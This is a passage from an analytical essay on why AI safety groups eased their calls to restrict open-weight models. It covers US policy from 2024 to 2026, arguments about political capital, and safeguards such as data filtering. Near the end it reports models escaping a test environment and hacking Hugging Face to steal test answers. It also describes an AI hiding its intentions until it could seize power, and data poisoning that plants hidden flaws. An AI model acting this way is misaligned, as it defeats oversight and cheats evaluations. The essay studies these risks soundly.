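His reasoning also applies in reverse. Someone who gave up on restraint because Chinese companies would publish anyway should reconsider if those companies start holding models back, but someone who came to value openness for its own sake should not. If DeepSeek withholds a leading model under its new policy, safety researchers' reactions will show which position is more common among them.

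## Did US politics change minds?

Casper works on managing open releases because he thinks nobody can stop them. American advocates may have softened because the US government would never pass the limits they wanted.

This could happen without anyone changing their mind about the danger. Suppose a group thinks a law on open weights would prevent harm worth 100 units, and that campaigning for it would use up 5 units of money and goodwill. With a 10% chance of success, the campaign is worth 10 units, so the group should go ahead. If an election cuts the chance to 2%, the campaign is worth only 2 units, less than it uses up, so the group should stop. If the chance later returns to 10%, the group should start again.

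If US politics caused the softening, safety groups should have gone quiet after Trump's victory in November 2024 and spoken up again in mid-2026, when Washington began to consider restrictions.

### Washington before Trump's return

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that asked the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department gave the job to one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332.

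The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on the risk of losing control of AI, sent one of them. MIRI (2024) argued that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm, and that the government should prevent releases against the public interest. Its main reason was that nobody can reliably establish the limits of a model's abilities, even after training, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. But MIRI also thought that current systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that their value to outside researchers was an important reason to make them more open.

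Other groups asked more directly for legal limits. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Future of Life Institute supported the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill on export controls, but wanted Congress to stop developers from getting around it by publishing their weights.

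In July 2024, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time", to monitor the risks, and to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

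NTIA admitted that evidence of danger might arrive only after someone had built or released a dangerous model, which for an open model could be too late. It also recommended measuring the gap between open and closed models, which would show how much warning closed models give.

The report was not a defeat for people who wanted limits only on future models. It may even have lent respectability to the tripwire that the Carnegie paper proposed two months later. But the federal government had now declined to limit open weights while a Democrat was still president.

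### Narrower bills

California came closer to passing a law. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the models down. Some people feared that the shutdown requirement would make it impossible to publish weights, because a developer can't switch off other people's copies. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the requirement applied only to models the developer controlled.

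Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an existing model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower that figure. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, whereas an earlier version had required "reasonable assurance". The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

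Under SB 1047, a developer could still have been liable if its model "materially enabled" someone else to cause a disaster, so publishing a highly dangerous model would have been legally risky. But the bill did not ban open-weight models as a category, and its supporters at the Center for AI Safety were making allowances for open models three months before the presidential election.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in September 2024. Many people thought he did so to protect OpenAI, according to Gizmodo. Lawmakers asked for less in SB 53, their 2025 bill. After committee amendments, developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, and companies with annual revenue below $100 million would be exempt, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers reduced their demands after both the veto and Trump's victory,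 but the veto is the likelier cause because a California bill needs the governor's signature, not the president's.

The Center for AI Policy drafted one federal bill in April 2024 and another a year later, which allows a cleaner comparison. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) called for permits, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. According to Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause reading in *RTFB*, a system that could pose major security risks would need separate permits for its hardware, training, weights and deployment. When deciding on a weights permit, officials would consider whether the developer limited access to people with their own permits. A developer that lets anyone download the weights could hardly meet that condition.

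Lighter duties, such as registration and monthly testing, began at 10²⁴ training operations, slightly more than it took to train the largest Llama 2 model. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal "abjectly unconstitutional".

The second draft came out three months into Trump's term and was much narrower. It kept deployment permits but exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Even leading models cost hundreds of millions, so the exemption probably covered nearly every developer of open models at the time. The group asked for less even though its director, Jason Green-Lowe, was as worried as before, at least in public. He still expected the largest models to become smarter and more powerful than the people controlling them within a few years.

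Trump's return is one possible reason for the change. Another is that the group listened to its critics. Mowshowitz, who shared its aims, had thought the 2024 computing threshold was too low. A higher threshold also makes sense for anyone who has concluded that small models are mostly harmless.

### The change of administration

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and signed another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for an AI Action Plan. The government asked the public what the plan should cover, and the Open Source Initiative welcomed the chance to comment on open source in *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan*.

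The White House published its AI plan in July 2025. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, the White House called for "leading open models founded on American values" and said they have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

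Nathan Lambert compared the two administrations in Interconnects. Biden's order barely addressed open models, beyond including them in its testing rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. NTIA's report was far more favourable to them but had much less power to set the agenda. The Action Plan gave openness White House backing. In practice, the government went from tolerating open weights, while keeping the option to restrict them, to promoting them.

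The plan still included safety work. The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. A safety group could work with the administration on all of these as long as it did not fight the administration over open weights.

If Washington's attitude mattered most, groups elsewhere should have softened less. One European example fits. In February 2026 *Beyond the Binary*, from a Brussels think tank, still called for developers to demonstrate that a model was safe before releasing it widely. The Center for AI Policy in Washington had exempted most open developers a year earlier. But these are only two organisations, and they may have disagreed all along.

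### Washington reconsiders

The political climate began to change in June 2026. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June. The next day, OpenAI proposed a federal framework for governing the most capable systems. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act at about the same time, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Later that month, Anthropic proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

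David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, opposed the push for approvals. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he used the Chinese model's success to argue that America was "tying itself in knots" while other countries ignored its rules.

Other officials drew a different lesson from K3. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

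Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists further measures that officials floated, including an emergency declaration to restrict dealings with Chinese models, a ban on their use in government, and warning letters from financial regulators. Officials said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5, but Moonshot denied distilling other models. Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have contributed much to Moonshot's K3.

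American companies objected quickly. On 22 July, 179 startups signed a letter against a ban. Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026) reports their claim that almost half of the startup products they had surveyed were built directly on Chinese open models.

Two days later, 25 organisations published a separate letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 133 signatories by 28 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August, and Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) put the number above 250 by September.

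The letter, which doesn't mention China, acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use and relying on a few closed models gives a country single points of failure. It asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, accept distillation as a normal technique, and use targeted laws against unlawful copying.

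The longer list of signatories that Microsoft published includes EleutherAI and Goodfire, which both do interpretability research, but not MIRI, the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute.

### Who stood to gain?

Nvidia sells chips, and it sells more of them when more people run models, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Many of the startups need cheap models to build on. On the other side, Anthropic sells access to closed models and would lose business if customers could download something nearly as good. It was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year and preparing to go public, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

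Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's business model helps predict its position. This is less true of OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models but signed within days of the letter's publication. Perhaps they signed because the letter committed them to little, as it does not require anyone to publish a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that after Anthropic refused to sign, people including Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business.

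Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He accepted that open models may carry extra risk, but thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce it, because the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate businesses. He also conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He asked for three other measures, all of which also have commercial effects.

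| What Anthropic asked for | Its stated reason | Likely commercial effect |
|---|---|---|
| No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling | To keep authoritarian governments from building stronger AI than the US | Fewer sales for Nvidia, and weaker Chinese rivals for Anthropic |
| Action against industrial-scale distillation | Distillation lets Chinese developers get closer to the frontier than their chips would allow | Protection for Anthropic's own models |
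| Mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | To find cyber, biological and alignment risks before release | Costs for Anthropic too, but possibly an outright barrier for the most capable open models |

Amodei agreed with the companies' letter about competition and customer control. He rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his main counterexample. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

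Uren repeats a claim that conflicts with the spirit of Amodei's denial. A source Axios described as close to the Trump administration said leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months. The source is anonymous and names no company, so the claim is weak evidence against Anthropic in particular.

Masnick (2026) made a better objection in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, arguing that Anthropic would ban everything that makes open models good. Whether this is fair depends on how the tests work. If testers leave the safeguards in place, a capable open model might pass easily. If they strip the safeguards first, as any downloader could, the same model might fail, and the government could then block its release under Anthropic's June proposal. Developers of the most capable open models would then face something close to a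 ban, although less capable models would be unaffected.

Anthropic's position is therefore compatible with its denial, but it is not soft, since Seger and colleagues recommended roughly the same thing in 2023. Amodei later said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models". According to Kahn, he also argued that Anthropic tries to design proposals that burden frontier developers more than their smaller competitors. Sacks still considered this an attempt to write rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

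### Did safety groups return to restraint?

Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety discussed the dispute in its newsletter. *AISN #78* made much the same case about misuse as Seger and colleagues, and disputed the companies' argument about defence on the grounds that attackers generally have the advantage. Yet it did not call for a ban or any other limit on open weights, although officials were openly discussing limits.

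One newsletter can't represent a whole field, but other evidence is consistent with it. Mowshowitz supported a shutdown bill that exempts open models, and Alexander found most organisations neutral in August, after the officials' threats. Some writers did call for restrictions, as in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, but that article is specifically about Chinese models.

In September, Hedlin responded to the narrowing gap between open and closed models by urging the US government to make safer open models a national priority. He feared that the US would otherwise leave the world's open models to China.

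| Period | US politics | What safety groups and writers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | NTIA collects comments | MIRI wants confidence of safety before release; the Center for AI Policy drafts permits for weights |
| July to September 2024 | NTIA advises against restrictions for now; Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports a bill with exemptions for fine-tuning |
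| January to July 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order; the Action Plan backs open weights | The Center for AI Policy exempts developers that spend under $1 billion on training |
| June to August 2026 | Officials weigh limits on Chinese open models | The Center for AI Safety repeats the warning about misuse but asks for no limits |
| September 2026 | Senators draft a power to block unsafe models | Hedlin asks for safer American open models |

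The officials' threats are an imperfect test, because they were mainly about theft and competition with China. A rule that stops an American bank from using K3 does little to prevent bioterrorism, and the US government can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in Beijing. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Groups that stayed out of a trade dispute may still have wanted limits on dangerous models from any country.

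The safety bills are a better test. The Frontier Act, by Obernolte and Trahan, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of frontier models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A group that had wanted legal limits on dangerous weights all along could have asked Congress to make these new powers cover their publication. Anthropic had already asked for mandatory tests to cover open models. None of the safety groups discussed here made covering open models a priority.

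Open-source developers were better organised. Slater describes how they persuaded California lawmakers to change recent bills that had assumed one company controls a product after release. A safety group considering whether to push for limits on weights would have had to expect the same opposition in Washington, from more than 250 organisations with far more money. The chance of success may therefore have stayed low even after officials became willing to consider restrictions. Safety groups' silence in 2026 thus doesn't prove they had stopped wanting limits.

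*Pacing the Frontier* counts against the narrower idea that the AI safety community softened because it was afraid of the Trump administration. On 28 July, four days after the companies' letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. Amodei and Clark both signed. Willison reports that it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Sacks had been attacking much milder proposals for weeks, so people who were keeping quiet to avoid offending the White House would hardly have asked then for a way to slow down the whole industry.

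## Was it a choice about where to spend political capital?

Asking Washington for a way to slow down the whole industry was itself controversial, so the people willing to do it may have been choosing which controversies to take on. Political capital is the goodwill and attention that a group uses up when it presses for something unpopular. Greenblatt in June 2025 and Alexander in August 2026 made the fullest arguments, from different premises, that the AI safety community should not use its political capital on open weights.

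### Greenblatt's advice

*When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* is about models at the first dangerous biological threshold, where a model can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. Greenblatt was writing mainly for people whose greatest worry is AI takeover. He expected open models at this threshold to cause many deaths, but thought they would probably reduce the risk of takeover enough to outweigh those deaths, because they help outside safety researchers and let the public see what AI can do. He also thought fighting supporters of open weights would use up political capital, since several important groups like open models.

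He put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, so he valued even a small reduction in that risk highly. He accepted that the trade probably wouldn't make sense if he expected companies and governments to handle later risks well.

He used "advocate" to mean writing op-eds, lobbying, organising company employees or running social media campaigns, not simply saying that a release is bad. He would not campaign for these releases either, and he thought a company that published a model with a reasonable chance of being over the threshold would usually be acting unilaterally and aggressively. The table pairs his examples of what people should and should not say.

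| Subject | What Greenblatt advises against saying | What he thinks people should say, if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A company's safety policy | A company now writing its policy should promise not to publish weights that substantially help amateurs make such weapons | Companies keep to their policies badly, and the policies are weak |
| A particular release | The release did great net harm by helping amateurs | The company published a model that exceeded its own threshold |
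| Where the threshold lies | The company should stop publishing earlier, at the first substantial help | The company's tests are shoddy and it has barely justified its threshold |

He also favoured criticising companies that weaken their safety policies without a serious explanation. And he wanted people to press developers to filter virology out of their training data and to call publicly for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. A campaigner who followed this advice could still harshly criticise a developer of open models, but for broken promises and poor testing.

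Greenblatt thought publishing weights would probably become harmful once a model could make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy itself and keep running without human help. Even then he wasn't sure a campaign would be worthwhile, because he guessed that large companies and governments would no longer want such models published. Political capital therefore matters less to his argument than it first appears. At the first threshold he would have little reason to oppose a release even if doing so used no political capital, and at the higher ones he expects others to prevent most releases.

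### Alexander's rule for acting early

Political capital matters much more in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Alexander argues that the public resents paying to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet, then demands drastic action after the first small one. His examples include the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID. He therefore considers calling for action in advance thankless and a heavy use of political capital, and would do it only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late.

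Takeover meets that condition. A superintelligent system planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and the alignment research needed to stop it could take years. Alexander doesn't think misuse of open weights meets it. If criminals use open models for hacking, he expects billions of dollars of damage, then a ban, long before the internet collapses. (He allows that defenders using AI might cope, so that no ban is needed.)

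Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier, but notes that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks the government will panic as soon as someone kills two people with AI's help.

He also believes the coalition for open weights is so strong that fighting it now would use up all the community's goodwill and still fail. He thinks the coalition has a point, because without open weights people would find it harder to own the AI they depend on. He therefore wants to give supporters a chance to prove that defenders can manage, though he would be shocked if they did. He advises publishing an honest prediction, taking no action, and leaving the response to governments and others after the first disaster.

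### Would a small disaster come first?

Alexander thinks the best objection to all this is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attacks during the short period when AI gives only slight help. The first AI-assisted attack could then be catastrophic.

A rough model shows what the objection depends on. Suppose would-be attackers make r attempts a year, a fraction q of those attempts cause a small disaster that investigators trace to AI, and T is the number of years between slight help and catastrophic help. If the attempts are independent and come at a steady rate, the chance that the whole period passes without a warning is

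e^(−r × q × T)

If there were two attempts a year and a quarter of them gave a warning, the chance of seeing no warning in a year would be about 61%. These numbers are invented, but bioterrorism has been so rare that a period without warnings would not be surprising.

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If attempts in the example rose to eight a year, the chance of no warning would fall to about 14%. But if the period also shrank to six months, the chance would go back up to 37%. His reply helps only if attempts increase faster than the period shortens.

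The fraction q could also be small. If an attack kills two people, nobody can tell that it would have killed only one without a model's help. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker used a model. An open model run on a private computer leaves no records with a company, although police may seize the computer.

A deeper problem with the example of doubling is that Alexander describes someone sending anthrax by post. Anthrax doesn't spread from victim to victim as a pandemic virus does, so a somewhat more skilful attacker kills somewhat more people. Greenblatt, however, expected most of the deaths to come from a small chance of starting a lethal pandemic. In that case, more skill mainly raises the chance that an attempt works at all, and the first success could be the large disaster. Failed attempts would give a warning only if somebody noticed them.

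Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar worry in July 2026. *On Kimi K3* (2026) discusses how the Chinese model beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on a test of judgement in computational biology, an area where he thought "plausibly not much happens until suddenly quite a lot happens".

Alexander's other reply is better. He thinks hacking alone will get people's attention, and since criminals attempt hacks every day, that doesn't depend on a rare bioterrorist. But his reply works only if a damaging hack leads to limits on open weights early enough to prevent the biological attack.

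The best recent evidence on how politicians react is an incident Alexander cites. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Soon afterwards, Representative Ted Lieu cited the attack when he and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. This fits Alexander's theory, but Mowshowitz thought the reaction was muted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at the Capitol that the attack had not really come up. Mowshowitz concluded that society probably won't respond in earnest until something catastrophic happens or people are seriously hurt.

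Lieu and Moran's bill also exempts open models. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed and did limited damage, so the episode is a poor guide to what Congress would do after a very damaging attack with an open model.

Even a quick ban on open-weight models would leave every published model in circulation. Under Alexander's rule, the case for acting early depends on whether waiting for the first disaster would be too late. For open weights, that depends on how much more damage than the first disaster people could do with models they had already downloaded. A ban on later models might come in time if the existing ones could help with only small attacks. But if one of them could also help with a far larger attack, misuse of open weights would belong in the same class as takeover, where Alexander supports acting early.

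Waiting could also lead to harsher controls. If a government can't recall a dangerous model, Mowshowitz expects it to watch or restrict people instead, and he thinks withholding the model would have left everyone much freer. Alexander doesn't count the harm from a panicked response against his plan.

### Precedent, credibility and candour

Some people want to oppose open-weight releases before they become very dangerous, to set a precedent for later. Greenblatt was not persuaded, because this would mean big fights over a demand that the campaigners only half believed in, for a win of doubtful value. He wasn't sure that campaigning against open models would ever be productive.

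This is a good argument against banning models that are still mostly harmless. It is less convincing against smaller precedents, such as a company's promise to stop publishing at a stated level of danger. Greenblatt would hold a company to that promise once it existed, but at the first biological threshold he advises people not to ask for it, so someone else has to ask or the company has to volunteer.

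A commenter under Greenblatt's post thought some people should say in advance that such releases are a terrible idea, so that others will listen to them after things go wrong. This is compatible with the advice of both Greenblatt, who was sympathetic to people who simply call a release unacceptably dangerous, and Alexander, who wants the community to publish its predictions. The objection applies to organisations that say nothing at all.

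Warnings build credibility only if they prove roughly right, including about timing. One of Seger's co-authors had already conceded that their paper overstated the evidence on biology. Mowshowitz complains that critics constantly call on "doomers" to change their minds because some predicted disaster hasn't arrived. A forecast that names a capability and a date would be riskier than a general warning, but it would earn more trust if it came true.

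Silence can also look like concealment. Alexander thought it reasonable for supporters of open weights to suspect the safety community of organising against them, because its beliefs about misuse and loss of control imply that open models are dangerous. He is willing to support good policies that happen to harm open weights, but he wants their advocates to admit the harm without treating it as a selling point.

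Anthropic's July statement falls short of that standard. Alexander found it ambiguous because he could find no explanation of what should happen once open models have dangerous hacking skills, which the industry expects within a year. A franker statement would have said that the mandatory tests Amodei wanted might prevent the release of the best open models.

It isn't clear how much goodwill the community saves by staying quiet about open weights. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) lists trying to prevent the release of model weights as one way the community seeks power, whatever its motives. Ngo argued that people resist anyone who seems to be gaining power, and he cited an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI as one example of this backlash. He expected more people to join the safety coalition as AI improved, and he didn't want it to alienate them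 first.

A later reviewer of that essay thought it had aged badly. The reviewer believed that American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent, so AI safety would have become divisive however politely its advocates behaved. Events in 2026 give this some support, because most organisations had stayed neutral and supporters of open weights suspected them anyway. Mowshowitz also complains that critics accuse bills of "killing open source" even when the bills don't restrict open models in practice. If the community is blamed either way, staying quiet saves staff time and attention but preserves little goodwill.

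### Do two writers speak for the community?

Greenblatt and Alexander have each written a document in which they expect harm from open weights but decline to campaign against them. This is the direct evidence we would expect if people had kept their beliefs and only stopped pressing them. Alexander is the clearer example because Greenblatt also thinks releases at the first threshold do more good than harm.

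The timing also fits. Ngo was writing about backlash by August 2024, before Trump's election victory and the release of DeepSeek's R1. He said he wanted to raise awareness and was not recommending any particular response, but his essay shows that people in the community were already discussing political backlash in the year when several of the mixed positions appeared.

Neither Greenblatt nor Alexander claims to report other people's reasons. Alexander says most safety organisations are neutral, then explains his own neutrality. Greenblatt wrote partly to reduce "poorly targeted advocacy", which suggests that in mid-2025 he thought some of his readers might still campaign. Their essays may have persuaded people or expressed what people already thought, but nobody seems to have measured either.

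The organisations' own publications are consistent with the same reasoning but don't state it. In its August newsletter, the Center for AI Safety asked for no limits on open weights and gave no political reason for this. It was more direct about the pace of AI development, warning that models may keep escaping unless developers deliberately slow down.

The Future of Life Institute's July newsletter, *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), led with the attack on Hugging Face, the employees' letter about slowing down, and the institute's grades for AI companies. It called a verifiable pause "politically popular" and did not mention the technology companies' letter on open weights. In 2024 the institute asked Congress to stop developers from using open releases to get around export controls, so its priorities may have changed. It could equally have thought the companies' letter unimportant,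 as Mowshowitz did.

No funder of AI safety work seems to have said that it avoided open weights to save political capital, either. This counts only slightly against the explanation, because a group that keeps quiet to preserve goodwill has little to gain from saying so.

Other writers also expect governments to block the most dangerous open releases, which makes staying silent seem less risky. Leicht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks states will not let developers openly release models above some level of risk. Dave Kasten, another commentator in the same newsletter, can't imagine the US security establishment letting private individuals pose threats on the scale of a hostile state. Anyone who believes this can leave the job to governments without having become more favorable to open weights.

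At least one organisation, the Brussels think tank CFG, kept working on the issue. Its *Beyond the Binary* reported in February 2026 that developers had no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warned the EU that policies designed for ordinary open-source software could undermine the specialised rules that open-weight AI needs. Either CFG thought this work would take less political capital in Brussels than in Washington, or it did not accept that the community should save its effort for something else.

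## What other changes in thinking could explain it?

Alexander can save his political capital for the risk of AI takeover partly because he no longer believes that publishing a model lets anyone build the next one. He changed his mind for reasons unrelated to uplift studies, China or Washington. Other people may have come to fear concentrated power more, found technical ways to make open models safer, or joined the field later.

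### From leaked algorithms to computing power

In 2016, Alexander assumed that AI would be an algorithm that could leak. If he had been right, every release would have increased the risk of takeover, because anyone who downloaded a system could have developed it further, no matter how careless they were.

This picture missed how much less it costs to run a model than to train one. By Seger and colleagues' estimates, training the largest version of Llama 2 once cost as much as running a copy continuously for roughly 50 to 100 years. Publishing the weights therefore gave Llama 2 many new users without giving them the means to train its successor.

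If computing power decides who can build the best systems, the companies that own it stay ahead of the people who download open models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander puts their lead at about six months. If the companies learn to make their closed models trustworthy, he argues, those models will have six months to warn people about dangerous open ones and help them prepare. Nobody yet knows how to make closed models trustworthy, so he doesn't think open-weight hobbyists are ruining something the companies have under control.

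The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in 2026, also places little emphasis on takeover. It omits loss of control from its list of risks, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse than closed release does. The two organizations also expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing. Both conclusions suit Z.ai's interests because it publishes open models, though the organizations promise to add loss of control if the evidence changes.

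Alexander goes too far when he writes that people can use an open model "but not improve upon it", since developers fine-tune open models all the time. In the 2024 Hear This Idea podcast episode *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, Seger praised open-source developers for getting the abilities of very large models into much smaller ones. The argument from computing power will also weaken once a downloaded model can speed up AI research, which is where Greenblatt set one of his later thresholds.

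This change came too early to explain what happened after 2023. Seger and colleagues already knew that a few companies held most of the computing power, and their paper was mainly about misuse. The change may still have made it easier for the community to soften later. Society can prepare for misuse by improving its defences, but it could hardly have prepared for thousands of amateur frontier laboratories.

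### Power in a few hands

Withholding a dangerous model keeps it from criminals but leaves the company in sole control of it. Someone who comes to fear powerful companies or governments more should therefore tolerate more openness, even if they still think open models are dangerous. Alexander shares some of this fear, and thinks open weights could decide whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

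The fear of concentrated power is older than the softening on open-weight models. Analysts at Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, called concentrated power a fundamental risk of AI and noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it in an earlier paper. They were writing after April 2024 and complained that policy debates often ignored the risk, so the worry was apparently not yet widespread.

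Two years later, Konwinski (2026) wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that he had grown increasingly uneasy over the previous few months. He accepted that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and help people develop biological weapons, but worried that a handful of companies were starting to decide who could work at the frontier. He rejected "openness at all costs" and wanted a well-funded research commons. Konwinski is a technology entrepreneur with no known record of urging restraint in 2023, so he is not an example of softening.

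Elizabeth Seger is a better test, because she led the 2023 case for restraint and has since worked for two organisations that promote openness. In 2023 she and her co-authors doubted that open models would reduce the leading companies' control over frontier development, and they called it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks. Just after Britain's general election in July 2024, when she was director of technology policy at Demos, a London think tank, she told the podcast Hear This Idea that open release does more good than harm in the vast majority of cases, and that the exceptions might be far in the future. She seems to have come to expect the danger later than she did in 2023.

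Concern about power doesn't explain that shift. In the interview, Seger agreed that open models make people less dependent on big companies, since a government that can't afford to buy access can build on a free model. But she doubted that open models do much to spread power, because only a handful of companies can pay to train the best ones. If India built its public services on an American open model, she said, the United States would know how the model worked, and the model would carry its developer's values.

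Demos later made a stronger case for openness. According to Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025), the Demos report *The Open Dividend* urged Britain to make AI models, data, computing and safety tools more openly accessible as a national strategy. Mozilla, which supported the report, also warned about a few firms holding all the power.

Seger now leads work on global AI governance at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, according to her OECD profile, *Elizabeth Seger*. The institute's *Open Source* (2026) recommends openness to countries that can't compete with the frontier companies of the US and China. It advises them to adapt existing open models and build tools and data around them, because a national model built from scratch would fall behind within months. But it warns that open models don't free a country from foreign chips and cloud services. Huawei, for example, has marketed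 DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa.

The institute published that paper in February 2026, and it doesn't show what Seger herself thinks. In May she co-wrote *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, which mentions open weights only in a warning about poisoned training data. The article cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden flaw in models of very different sizes. An attacker could use this method to spread flaws through many open models. The article takes no position on whether developers should publish weights.

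Seger has therefore changed her emphasis, and probably her sense of timing, but she has not publicly withdrawn the argument that developers should keep some models closed. In both 2023 and 2024, she considered concentrated power and thought open models would do little about it. Alexander is the clearer example of someone who became more patient with open weights because of this concern.

### Protections that survive a download

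In 2023, Kaufman saw no way to avoid tight restrictions on language models unless someone found safeguards that users couldn't trivially remove. If researchers had since found such safeguards, people who shared his reluctance would have had a good reason to soften.

The most promising method is to filter the training data. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, when it learns from trillions of words. Training it afterward to refuse harmful requests leaves that knowledge in place. If the developer deletes texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining, such as how to make viruses more harmful, the model will contain much less of that knowledge for a downloader who removes the refusals. To restore it, the downloader has to collect the missing material and train the model on it.

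Filtering is difficult because dangerous texts are rare. Suppose 100,000 documents in a collection of one billion are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 95,000 dangerous documents and misses 5,000, but it also throws out about ten million harmless ones. A developer can reduce this waste by running a fast filter over everything and a slower, more accurate one over whatever the first one flags. In this example, the second filter would process only about 1% of the collection.

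In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues built a multi-stage filter. Casper and colleagues report that it used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model and significantly reduced the model's knowledge of biological risks, although it also removed many harmless documents. Kyle O'Brien is the second author of Casper's paper, so this isn't an independent assessment. But Casper and colleagues also report that researchers found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to say why the results differed, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering.

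Filtering seems to last best when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for niche scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as toxic language. A developer that wants lasting protection may therefore have to publish a model that is poor at ordinary biology. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

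Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, will need stricter filters, or whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless texts. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

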